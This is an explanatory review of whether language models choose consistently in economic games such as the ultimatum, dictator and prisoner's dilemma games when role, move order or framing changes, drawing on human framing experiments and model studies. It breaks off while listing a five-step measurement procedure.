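# Consistency of AI model behaviour across role, turn order and framing in behavioural evaluations

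## What is being tested, and with which tasks?

A behavioural evaluation puts a language model in a situation and records what the model chooses. Many of the situations come from experimental economics, a field that studies how people divide money, trust strangers and pay for shared goods by having them play small games with fixed rules. Researchers now give the same games to models and treat the choices as signs of fairness, cooperativeness, trust or selfishness. In doing so, they assume that the model would choose much the same if the task were presented as a different story, if the model had another role in it, or if the prompt listed its parts in another order. A model is consistent, in the sense used here, if its choices stay much the same under these changes.

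The ultimatum game with $10 is a convenient example. One player, the proposer, offers some of the money to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps the agreed part. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A researcher can put this one game to a model in at least four ways:

1. The model is the proposer and names an offer.
2. The model is the responder and names the smallest offer it would accept.
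3. A human user is the proposer and asks the model how much to offer.
4. The model has a $10 workplace bonus to divide with a colleague. If the colleague turns the division down, the employer takes the whole bonus back.

Suppose a model answers $5, $1, $3 and $4. The first and last answers should match, because the two prompts offer the same actions with the same consequences and differ only in the story. The $1 and the $3 are harder to judge. Someone who offers half but would accept a tenth is not obviously inconsistent, and neither is someone who is generous with their own money but advises a client to offer a little less. Judging whether such answers conflict requires a theory of what produces them.

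### The games and their selfish solutions

In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a recipient, who has no say. A player who cares only about money keeps it all.

The ultimatum game also lets the responder veto the offer. A purely self-interested responder accepts any positive amount because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. People don't behave this way. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tallied earlier experiments and found that 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

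In the trust game, a first mover sends any part of a sum to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, say by three, and the partner chooses how much to return. A selfish partner returns nothing, so a first mover who expects selfishness sends nothing, and the players miss out on the gain from the multiplication.

In the public goods game, each player has a sum of money and may pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing. With four players and a multiplier of 2, each dollar paid in returns $2 to the group but only 50 cents to the contributor. A self-interested player therefore pays in nothing, and four such players end up poorer than four who pay in everything.

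In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect, where T > R > P > S. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect, even though both would get more if they both cooperated.

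Many people depart from these solutions. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which people give money away as dictators, refuse low offers, and cooperate with strangers in one-shot dilemmas. Researchers treat the distance between a choice and the selfish solution as evidence of a disposition, meaning a tendency that persists across contexts and helps to predict choices in new ones. This inference is easier in some games than in others. An ultimatum proposer may offer half to be fair or to avoid a refusal. The recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse, so a gift there is better evidence of generosity.

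### From game to prompt

A researcher who tests a chat model usually writes a system prompt, which comes first and sets the general conditions, and a user message, which asks the question. In a commercial product, the company that runs the service writes the system prompt. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses typical prompts. Its system prompt assigns the role in a short sentence, "You are a proposer" or "You are a responder", and its user message asks for one whole number out of $100. The responder never sees an offer and instead names the least it would accept, so the players no longer move in turn and neither knows the other's move. This change may matter a little even for people, since Capraro and colleagues mention suggestions that responders refuse slightly less often when they see the offer first.

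A prompt can also assign a persona, which is a character or set of traits to adopt while playing a role (a position in the game). In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told each player in a $10 ultimatum game to be greedy, fair or selfless, and the models almost always picked strategies that fitted the instruction. This is good evidence that models follow personas, but weak evidence about what they would do without one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes work in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on personality questionnaires stayed stable when it was tested every two weeks for about four months, but changed when prompts gave the model a character.

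Answers also vary by chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token each time; at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can yield $5 on one run and $4 on the next. Temperature 0 gives nearly perfect repetition, but *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that it may be the setting least like ordinary use. Answers can still differ at temperature 0. Rounding in the arithmetic, changes in the provider's machines and unannounced updates of the model can all alter the output, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), which treats the updates as the worst of the three.

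For this reason, researchers repeat each prompt and study the distribution of answers. Comparing one answer of $5 with one of $4, as in the example above, would establish very little. Yadav and colleagues ran every game 10 times. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used 100 runs for each version of an ultimatum game at temperature 1.

### Payoffs and presentation

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, give a notation for the difference between the first and fourth versions of the $10 game. They write a decision environment, which for a language model is the prompt, as e = (x, z), where x contains every feature that affects payoffs and z contains everything else. In the ultimatum game, x includes the amount of money, the allowed offers, the players' roles, and the consequences of accepting or refusing. Whether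 the proposer is called "Participant 365", "Employee 47" or "Player A" belongs to z. Two prompts with the same x are payoff-equivalent, and the wording, story and labels that distinguish them are the frame.

If an evaluator cares only about x, and each x has a single best way of choosing, then a model that always chooses that way must behave identically under every z. Dong and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite each of seven games in 40 other settings. They then measured how well a rule fitted to a model's choices in some settings predicts its choices in another, a property they call behavioural portability. One of their dictator prompts is about a surprise performance bonus, which the model may share with an anonymous "Recipient #27". The endowment, permitted transfers and consequences are the same as in the plain version.

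Changing a model's role changes the decision it faces. In the ultimatum game, the proposer chooses an offer and the responder chooses the lowest offer to accept, and the two face different risks. Changing the order of moves often changes the decision too. In the trust game, a partner who already knows what the first mover sent faces a different decision from one who must guess. If a model answers differently in such cases, the difference alone doesn't show that it is inconsistent.

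The adviser version also changes x, since the money now belongs to a user, and it may call for a different standard. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples totalling 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were when made by a person and when made by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants rated dictator-game offers as less appropriate when they came from a model, although the most common response did not change. They did not rate refusals as less appropriate when they came from a model. Deciding for users, as these models did, goes further than advising them, but the result is a reason to doubt that the same norm applies to every role.

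The boundary between x and z is easy to cross by accident. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) set out to tell the classic games as everyday stories. For the ultimatum game, they rarely found a convincing reason why the proposer should lose the money when the responder refused. They let the proposer keep it, which changed the game because a refusal then costs only the responder. The prisoner's dilemma was harder still. Crowdworkers accepted only 34% of the scenarios that a GPT-3 model wrote for it, and when people and a model judged whether scenarios had the intended structure, up to 85% of the faulty ones passed. Yadav and colleagues changed the ultimatum game on purpose. In their version, a refusal starts a new round, up to a limit of five, so an early refusal is a bargaining move that costs the responder nothing yet.

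A rewrite that keeps the payoffs the same can still change the reasons for a choice. In the plain ultimatum prompt of Dong and colleagues, the other player is an anonymous participant. In two of their printed rewrites, it is a collaborator "who was also involved in the work". The dollars are the same, but many people would think that a collaborator has earned a share. A label can also change what players expect of each other. Fehr and Schmidt discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated more when its name suggested a community than when it suggested Wall Street, and they point out that the friendlier name may simply have made players more hopeful about each other. This can't happen in the dictator game, because the recipient makes no choice for the dictator to have expectations about. "Payoff-equivalent" therefore covers only actions and money, and an evaluator who also cares about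 desert has to include it in x.

### A theory that links the roles

To compare a proposer's answer with a responder's, one has to suppose that the same preferences lie behind both. Fehr and Schmidt offer the best-known proposal. They assume that some people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are on the losing side. For two players the formula is

U = own payoff − α × (shortfall behind the other) − β × (lead over the other)

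where a shortfall or lead counts as zero if there is none. The number α measures aversion to being behind and β aversion to being ahead, with β no larger than α, and at least 0 but below 1. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0.

Take the responder first, and call the whole sum 1. An offer of a share s below one half leaves the responder with s and the proposer with 1 − s, a shortfall of 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0. The responder therefore refuses whenever s − α(1 − 2s) is negative, and rearranging gives the threshold:

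refuse if s < α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 1/3, the threshold is 0.2, or $2 out of $10. The responder rejects an offer of $1, which is worth 1 − (1/3 × 8), or about −1.67, and accepts an offer of $3, which is worth 3 − (1/3 × 4), or about 1.67. The threshold is below one half for any α, so nobody with these preferences refuses an equal split.

The dictator's choice depends on β. A dictator who gives away a share s of up to one half keeps 1 − s and leads by 1 − 2s, so U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + s(2β − 1). If β is above 0.5, U rises with s until the split is equal, so the dictator gives half. If β is below 0.5, U falls as s rises, so the dictator keeps everything. With $10 and β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and an equal split is worth 5. With β = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6 and an equal split is still worth 5.

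By these thresholds, a player with β = 0.4 gives nothing as a dictator in the $10 game, but offers $2 as an ultimatum proposer if he knows the responder's α is 1/3, because the responder would refuse less. His preferences are the same in both roles. Some contradictions are visible only with the theory. A dictator who splits equally must have a β of at least 0.5. Since β cannot exceed α, his α is also at least 0.5, and a responder with such an α refuses anything under a quarter of the money. A model that gives away $5 as dictator and accepts $1 as responder therefore contradicts the theory. The same choices are consistent with plain altruism, because a player who is glad of every dollar the other player gets has no reason to refuse $1, since refusing would hurt both players.

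The formula also shows how much Chan and colleagues changed the game by letting the proposer keep their share after a refusal. Refusing $1 out of $10 now leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer with $9. With α = 1/3, refusing is worth −3 and accepting is worth −1.67, so a responder who refused $1 in the ordinary game accepts it here. The same reasoning applies to every low offer and every α, which means an inequality-averse responder never refuses in the altered game. Someone who treated the two versions as the same game with different framing would therefore see inconsistency in a model whose refusals changed as the theory predicts.

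Fehr and Schmidt suggested estimating α and β for each person in one game and testing the estimates in others. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* takes the first step with models by fitting the formula to ultimatum play with sums from 2 to 10. It compares offers within one sum and across sums. The theory gives some support for comparing across sums, because doubling all payoffs doubles every term of the formula and so leaves the best proportion unchanged, although whole-number offers make it impossible to split 3 equally. The estimate of β is less reliable because it rests on the average offer, and a proposer with a low β also makes substantial offers if he expects low ones to be rejected.

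How much a violation of Fehr and Schmidt's theory proves depends on how well the theory predicts behaviour, and it predicts people's behaviour only moderately well. It predicts that dictators will give either half or nothing, but in one well-known experiment, which Fehr and Schmidt cite as evidence against their theory, about 60% gave something in between. They reply that aversion to being ahead may not be linear, which would explain the result but removes the theory's simple threshold between giving nothing and giving half. Capraro and colleagues report a more awkward finding from a large study, in which eight standard measures of prosocial behaviour fell into three almost unrelated groups: altruism, punishment and inequality aversion. A model whose generosity as a dictator fails to predict its refusals as a responder may therefore be no less coherent than people are.

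### Three kinds of stability

"The model is consistent" can mean that it gives the same answer each time a researcher repeats a prompt, which psychologists call test–retest reliability. It can also mean that the model's average answer stays the same when the context changes. In a comparison of several models, it can mean that their ranking stays the same across contexts, so the most generous model in one context is also the most generous in the others. Psychologists call this rank-order stability.

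Stable averages, stable rankings and repeatable answers don't always occur together. If models A, B and C offer on average $5, $4 and $3 under neutral wording, and $4, $3 and $2 when the money is described as a workplace bonus, every average changes but the ranking stays the same. If instead A and B offer $4.90 and $5.00 under the first wording, and $5.00 and $4.90 under the second, each average changes by only $0.10 but the ranking flips. This is a real risk in games where many players offer about half. In both examples, each model could still give the same answer on every run of a given prompt. The change in the first example may not matter to someone choosing between models, but it does matter to someone who needs to know what A will offer in a new setting.

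Stability is easiest to find when a test is repeated. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models questionnaires repeatedly in English and Chinese and found high test–retest correlations for most of them, with GPT-5.4 among the steadiest. A model's profile still shifted between the two languages. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave mostly small models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most of the models answered alternate forms of the tests about as consistently as people do, but reversing the order of the answer options made their answers inconsistent.

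A model's answers can also be consistent because of a response bias. A model that tends to choose the high end of any scale, regardless of the question, will give consistent answers and score high on whatever trait the high end represents. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues on such grounds that a profile describes a model only if it recurs across items, framings or tasks.

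Psychologists measure whether rankings of people stay stable, for example whether Jack still values tradition more than Jane does some years later. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) adapted this measure to test whether one model still values tradition more than another when the conversation turns to a different topic. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts and computed Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and would average about 0.2 for five unrelated rankings. The mean W was 0.66, with 0.90 for expressions of surprise and 0.36 for fear. On a typical trait, a model's rank varied by more than three places out of nine between contexts, and four different models ranked first for joy in at least one context.

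## How much do role, order and framing change what people do?

People also choose differently when a game is renamed, when they play a different role in it, or when the order of moves changes. How much their choices shift gives some idea of what to expect from a model, although a user may reasonably want a model to be more consistent than a person.

The best-known framing experiment tests individual choices, with no second player. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a deadly disease. One would save a set number of people for certain, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Most people chose the certain programme when the options were worded as lives saved, but most chose the gamble when the same options were worded as deaths.

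### The name of the game

In games with two or more players, researchers have mostly changed labels. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game, with identical payoffs. Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, put the difference in cooperation at 34.6 percentage points, in a sample of 48. Liberman and colleagues also asked people who knew the players to predict their choices. These people expected the name to matter far less than it did, and the players' reputations did not predict who cooperated.

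Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Bernold and colleagues list 11 experiments on labels in social dilemmas, all played for real money. Eight report the size of the difference. These differences range from 34.6 points in the expected direction to 8.9 points in the opposite direction, with a median of about 10. The three with the most participants (204, 448 and 528) found differences of 10.7, 18.5 and 8.7 points, though the 8.7-point difference was not quite statistically significant. The median is only a rough guide because the list mixes two-player dilemmas with public goods games for up to ten players, and the effects are generally weaker in larger groups.

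Results also depend on which wordings a study compares. Most null results come from studies that compared a label with neutral wording, while most clear effects come from comparing a friendly label with an unfriendly one. This may be because people already treat an unlabelled dilemma as cooperative. Engel and Rand (2014) found that behaviour under neutral wording resembled behaviour under a cooperative frame, and that a competitive frame lowered cooperation. An evaluator who tests only a neutral and a friendly version could therefore miss a real sensitivity to labels.

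Bernold and colleagues made all of these comparisons in one experiment with 188 participants. They called the session the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or just "Game", repeated the title throughout the instructions, and had each participant confirm it on the computer before starting. In a public goods game played once, the title had no detectable effect on contributions. In a ten-round version with changing partners, people contributed more under the Community title than under the Wall Street title. Participants saw the results of each round, so a small difference at the start may have grown as they reacted to each other.

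Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the right thing*, used labels that describe the choice itself as good or bad. In their trade-off game, one person decides how much money three people get. The equal option pays 13 cents to each. The efficient option pays 15 cents to the decider, 23 to the second person and 13 to the third, so its total is higher (51 cents against 39) and the decider gets slightly more. One version calls the efficient option the "nice choice" and the equal option "not nice", and the other swaps the labels.

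Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, explains that only people who want to do the right thing, and accept the label as a guide to what that is, will change their choice when the labels are swapped. People who care about equality take 13 cents each under both sets of labels, and people who care about the total or their own pay take the efficient option under both. Capraro describes the effect of the labels as massive. The experiment makes a framing effect easy to find, because participants can almost read the experimenter's preferred answer from the labels, and following them costs at most 2 cents. However, in their review, Capraro and colleagues report similar effects with milder labels, such as "more fair" and "less fair".

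People who took the "nice" option were also more likely to give money in a dictator game and to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A choice that depends on the frame can therefore still help predict what the same person does elsewhere.

### Beliefs or preferences?

A label might change what a player wants, or only what the player expects others to do. These two effects are hard to tell apart in a prisoner's dilemma, because many people want to cooperate only if the other player will.

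Suppose the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and a player has α = β = 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her and mutual defection 1. Cooperating alone is worth 0 − (0.6 × 5) = −3, and defecting alone is worth 5 − (0.6 × 5) = 2. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, then

value of cooperating = 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

value of defecting = 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

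She cooperates if p is above 0.8. If a friendly name raises her estimate from 0.75 to 0.85, she switches from defecting to cooperating, even though her preferences haven't changed.

Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tested whether a game's name changes what players want or what they expect each other to do. When both players chose at the same time, calling the game the Community Game instead of the Stock Market Game raised cooperation, by 18.5 points according to Bernold and colleagues. When the players moved in sequence, the effect disappeared. The second mover already knew what the first had done, so the name could no longer affect that belief, but it should still have raised cooperation if it made people want to cooperate. The effect also disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own action. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that labels are coordination devices. Two conditional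 cooperators who choose at the same time can end up both cooperating or both defecting, and the name helps each guess which will happen. In sequential play, the first mover can bring about mutual cooperation by cooperating.

Dreber and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments with dictator games, where a label could affect giving only by changing preferences. Giving did not depend on the social label.

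Because these studies used different designs, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, ran both games with participants from the same pool. In their version of the dilemma, two players have 100 tokens each. In the first description, each player chooses how many tokens to transfer to the other, who receives double. In the second, each player chooses how many tokens to move from the other's account to their own, and the tokens left behind are doubled. Giving 30 in the first description and taking 70 in the second both leave the chooser with 70 tokens and give the other player 60. The instructions avoided the words "give" and "take".

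Among 106 players, cooperation was more than twice as high in the giving version. Players expected more cooperation from each other in that version, and those who expected more cooperated more. Among 96 dictators, the same change of description had no significant effect on transfers or beliefs. With only 48 dictators for each description, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the contrast with the dilemma fits well with the explanation that the description changes cooperation by changing beliefs.

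*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) also supports the idea that a game's name affects behaviour by changing what players expect of each other. In a repeated sequential dilemma, average contributions were higher under the Wall Street name than under the Community name, the reverse of the usual direction. The difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for players' expectations of each other. Ellingsen and colleagues had found no effect of the name in a sequential game. It may have mattered here because the game was repeated, so even a second mover had to guess what would happen in later rounds. However, controlling for stated beliefs is weaker evidence than changing the game, because people may report beliefs that justify their choices.

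Beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because labels had a large effect in the trade-off game, where only the decider acts. Wording has also changed giving in some dictator games. In *Mine or ours*, Bergh and Wichardt compared three sets of standard instructions in a classroom. Students gave an average of 35% when the instructions described a task of generosity and 52% when they described a task of distribution. The instructions also changed students' impressions of who was entitled to the money. Goerg and colleagues describe an experiment by Capraro and Vanzo (2019) in which dictators could either keep $0.50 or hand over all of it. People were more generous when the instructions referred to stealing or taking than when they referred to giving or donating.

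Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, suggest a third explanation, that wording brings a norm to mind and the norm influences the choice. On this view, wording changes a dictator's idea of proper conduct but not their basic concern for other people. Krupka and Weber (2013) found that people judge the same division of money as more appropriate when the dictator reaches it by giving than by taking. But a change in norms doesn't always change behaviour. Goerg and colleagues cite an experiment in which the description changed what people thought was fair sharing but not how much they gave.

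Evidence from the ultimatum game adds to the doubt. Capraro asked online participants what was morally right, and 92% of those asked about proposers said to offer half, while 72% of those asked about responders said to demand half. He then compared people's choices in the trade-off game with their play in the ultimatum game and found no sign that a wish to do the right thing drove offers or refusals. Inequality aversion fitted the data better. However, Capraro and colleagues cite a study by Eriksson and others (2017) in which responders refused fewer offers when the instructions described a refusal as "reducing the proposer's payoff". The two results are compatible if people consistently dislike unequal offers and are also somewhat reluctant to do what the instructions describe as harm, but that explanation still needs a direct test.

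The explanation that framing changes people's beliefs about what others will do is best supported for game names such as "Community" and "Wall Street". Wording that indicates who owns the money, or which choice is right, sometimes changes behaviour even when there is no other player whose choice people need to predict.

### Adding a way to take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed the actions available to dictators as well as the frame, so his versions are not payoff-equivalent. In the baseline, every participant had $5, and the dictator had another $5 and could pass any part of it to a partner in another room. In a second version, the dictator could also take $1 from the partner, and in a third, up to $5. A fourth version had the same options as the third, but participants first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for 30 minutes.

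| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The drop in giving is a problem for theories like Fehr and Schmidt's, in which people care only about the final amounts. Someone who would rather give $2 than nothing still has both options in the second version. She might prefer to take the dollar, but she has no reason to switch to giving nothing. Yet the share of givers fell by 36 percentage points, while according to Capraro and colleagues only about 20% of dictators took the dollar. Unless the groups differed to begin with, which is possible with only 24 people in the baseline, some people who would have given in the ordinary game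 gave nothing here.

List thinks the available options suggest a norm. In the ordinary game, a dictator who gives nothing makes the most selfish choice available, with money the experimenter has just handed over. If taking is possible, giving nothing becomes a moderate choice. The results with earned money fit this idea, since 66% of those dictators neither gave nor took. List calls the explanation speculative, and his experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

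Capraro and colleagues describe similar evidence from experiments that let people opt out of the dictator game. Some dictators paid $1 to avoid playing, although they could have played and kept everything. A gift in the dictator game may therefore be an attempt not to look selfish. This makes List's results a reason for caution about using a single dictator game to measure generosity, not evidence that people respond inconsistently to wording.

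### The same person in another role

Most of these experiments put different people in each condition, so they show how a group's average changes but not whether the more generous people in one condition are also the more generous in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They estimated each person's inequality-aversion parameters, α and β, from some of the choices and used them to predict others. Inequality aversion predicted the group's behaviour fairly well, but individuals' behaviour less well.

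This can happen because errors about individuals cancel in the total. Suppose a theory predicts that 40 particular people out of 100 will cooperate, and 40 people do. If 16 of them were among the 40 predicted to cooperate and 24 were among the other 60, then 40% of each group cooperated. The theory predicted the total correctly, but its predictions about who would cooperate were no better than chance. An evaluator who fits a rule to one model's choices in one role and applies it in another is predicting individual behaviour, which works less well for people than predicting group totals.

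A clear difference in behaviour between roles isn't necessarily inconsistent. Capraro describes people who refuse low offers as ultimatum responders but give nothing as dictators. He treats this as evidence of spite, meaning a desire to end up ahead of the other player, because he expects people who refuse out of dislike for inequality to give as dictators too. But Fehr and Schmidt's formula allows people who dislike inequality to refuse low offers and still give nothing, if they strongly dislike being behind (a high α) and mind being ahead less (a β below 0.5).

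People also seem to care more about another player in some positions than in others. *Hierarchical Bayesian analysis of outcome- and process-based social preferences and beliefs* estimated how much weight the same participants put on the other player's money in four situations. The average weight was highest when they were dictators, lower when they moved second in a prisoner's dilemma after their partner had cooperated, lower again when they moved first, and lowest when they moved second after their partner had defected. Some of this is plainly reciprocity, and few people would call it inconsistent to treat a cooperator better than a defector. But a single number for "concern for others", measured in one situation, would be wrong in the other three.

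A frame can also change how well a trait predicts behaviour, and therefore how valid a test of that trait appears. Before the public goods games, Bernold and colleagues had participants answer 15 questions about dividing money between themselves and another person, and used the answers to score each participant from competitive to altruistic. The score was most closely related to contributions under the Community title. Under the Wall Street title, participants seemed to disregard the preferences they had shown earlier.

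In dictator games, researchers sometimes have everyone decide as if they were the dictator, then draw at random whose decision counts. This gives them a decision from every participant instead of only half. A decision takes effect only if the draw makes that participant the dictator, so someone who cares only about consequences should choose the same with or without the draw. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2011) tested this in modified dictator games where a sacrifice by the dictator could create a larger gain for the other person. The most common choice was to make the sacrifice when roles were uncertain, but to be selfish when people knew their roles. The choice of method would therefore have changed a researcher's conclusion about whether most participants were selfish or wanted to raise the total payoff.

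### Who moves first, and who knows it

Changing the order of moves usually changes what players know, and this can affect behaviour more than most labels do. Ghidoni and Suetens compared simultaneous and sequential play in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed last round. In theory, two players can sustain cooperation under the same conditions in both orders, but sequential play reduces uncertainty because the second mover sees the first mover's choice before responding. When the incentives to cooperate were intermediate, sequential play raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points. Cooperation was very low in both orders when the incentives were very weak, and very high in both when they were very strong, so a researcher who tested only one of these extremes would have found little effect of move order.

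Order might also matter when it gives nobody any information. Suppose a proposer writes down an offer and the responder, without seeing it, then names the lowest amount they would accept. The responder knows no more than if both had written at the same time, so standard game theory treats the two procedures as the same game. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) varied the timing of such hidden moves in ultimatum games and in "weak link" games, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Timing affected behaviour in both, though not by much. This is closer to a pure framing effect than Ghidoni and Suetens's result, because only the description of the timing gives players a reason to think differently.

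Researchers also choose whether to let people react to a real move or to ask them in advance how they would respond to each possible move, which is called the strategy method. For example, a responder might name the lowest offer they would accept, or a second mover might state what they will do if the first player cooperates and what they will do if the first player defects. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, used this method to observe every participant in both positions. Each participant chose an action as first mover and a conditional action as second mover, and estimated how others would respond as second movers. These answers let the researchers compare six theories of what people want without having to guess what participants expected others to do.

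The strategy method also helps with the dispute about labels, because it fixes what the other players do. In their one-shot game, Bernold and colleagues asked participants how much they would contribute in response to different contributions by others. The pattern of answers did not depend on the game's title, which is what the beliefs explanation predicts. This is only weak support, because the title did not affect ordinary contributions in the one-shot game either, so there was no framing effect to explain.

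Brandts and Charness (2011) surveyed experiments that compared the strategy method with direct responses, and most of the comparisons found no difference. The clearest difference was in punishment, where people tended to punish less when they stated a plan than when they reacted to what another player had just done. Capraro and colleagues mention a slight difference in the opposite direction for ultimatum refusals. Stating a full plan can also bring a different norm to mind, because it makes people consider how to treat cooperators and defectors side by side. Answers from the two methods are therefore often comparable, but a difference in refusals or punishment could come from the method alone.

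## Does a model choose differently when the same game is described differently?

Language models often choose differently when the same game is described with a different story. Depending on the model and the game, the change can be almost total or too small to notice.

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran an early test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all now several generations old. They used four two-player games in which each player cooperates or defects. The games rank the four payoffs T, R, P and S differently, and so give a self-interested player different advice:

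- Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S): defect, whatever the other player does.
- Snowdrift, also known as Chicken (T > R > S > P): do the opposite of the other player.
- Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S): do the same as the other player.
- Prisoner's Delight (R > T > S > P): cooperate, whatever the other player does.

The system prompt set one of five scenes: a summit between two heads of state, a meeting between two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, or a chat between friends trying to reach a compromise. The user message gave the payoffs, which did not depend on the scene. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of scene and payoffs 300 times at temperature 0.8.

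In most scenes, GPT-4 cooperated in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and defected in the other two games. In the scene with a friend, it cooperated in all four games almost every time. Its explanations focused on the long-term relationship, although this conflicted with the rules in the prompt. The story may therefore have changed GPT-4's understanding of what was at stake rather than how much it valued cooperation.

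### One set of data, two verdicts

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed these results. They kept two of the five scenes, the business meeting and the chat between friends. They read the cooperation rates off Lorè and Heydari's published charts and converted them into counts out of 300. This gave 24 of the original 60 combinations of model, game and scene, or 7,200 decisions. Each cell in the table below gives the cooperation rate in the business scene, then in the friends scene.

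| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

Cooperation rose by 44 percentage points on average. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also computed a robustness score,

robustness = 1 − D / log 2

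where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. D is 0 if the model chooses identically in both scenes and log 2 if it always makes one choice in the first scene and always the other in the second. The score therefore runs from 1 (no change) to 0 (complete reversal).

They then reduced every effect by 30% to see whether their conclusion would hold if the true effects were smaller. This left an average robustness of 0.783 and an average rise in cooperation of 31 points. The 30% is an arbitrary safety margin, not an estimate of chart-reading error, so the figures in the table are a better guide to what the models did.

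The averages also hide large differences between games. Without the shrinkage, GPT-4's robustness averages about 0.50, but its scores are near 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift and above 0.9 in the other two games. Moderate changes in behaviour also lower the score only slightly. GPT-3.5's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma more than tripled, but its score there is still about 0.94.

Perhaps for this reason, the two papers reach opposite conclusions about GPT-3.5. Lorè and Heydari call it highly sensitive to context, while Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues find it the most robust of the three models. Lorè and Heydari used a regression to predict each model's choices from the game and the scene, and measured how much each game and scene contributed to the fit. For GPT-3.5, every scene contributed more than any game. But all its contributions add up to only about 0.05, compared with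 0.46 for LLaMa-2 and 0.88 for GPT-4. The friends scene alone contributed ten times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was thus sensitive to the scene only relative to how little the game affected it. Its stability was no sign of competence, since it defected most of the time even in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting always costs the defector money.

These effects are much larger than those in people, where changing the name of a social dilemma typically moved cooperation by about 10 points, but the two are not quite comparable. Three hundred runs of GPT-4 are more like one person answering 300 times than like 300 people, and one person who changes her mind also goes from 0% to 100%. The scenes also did more than rename the game. They gave the model a character to play, and "friends trying to reach a compromise" is close to an instruction to cooperate. Finally, each scene had only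 one version, so more runs make the estimate for that version more precise but can't show whether another story about friends would have the same effect.

### Forty descriptions of each game

Dong and colleagues addressed this last problem by giving each game 40 alternative descriptions. Their seven games were the dictator game, the ultimatum game (with the model as proposer), the trust game (with the model as first mover), a four-player public goods game, a choice between two lotteries, two-by-two games with random payoffs, and the beauty contest. In a beauty contest, everyone picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a given multiple of the average wins. They ran all seven on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1-nano, and three of them on DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length.

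They measured behavioural portability in five steps:

1. Draw payoffs at random, such as a dictator's endowment between $250 and $2,000, insert them into every description, and record the model's choices at temperature 1.
2. Pool the choices made under some of the descriptions, and fit a linear regression that predicts the choice from the payoffs alone.
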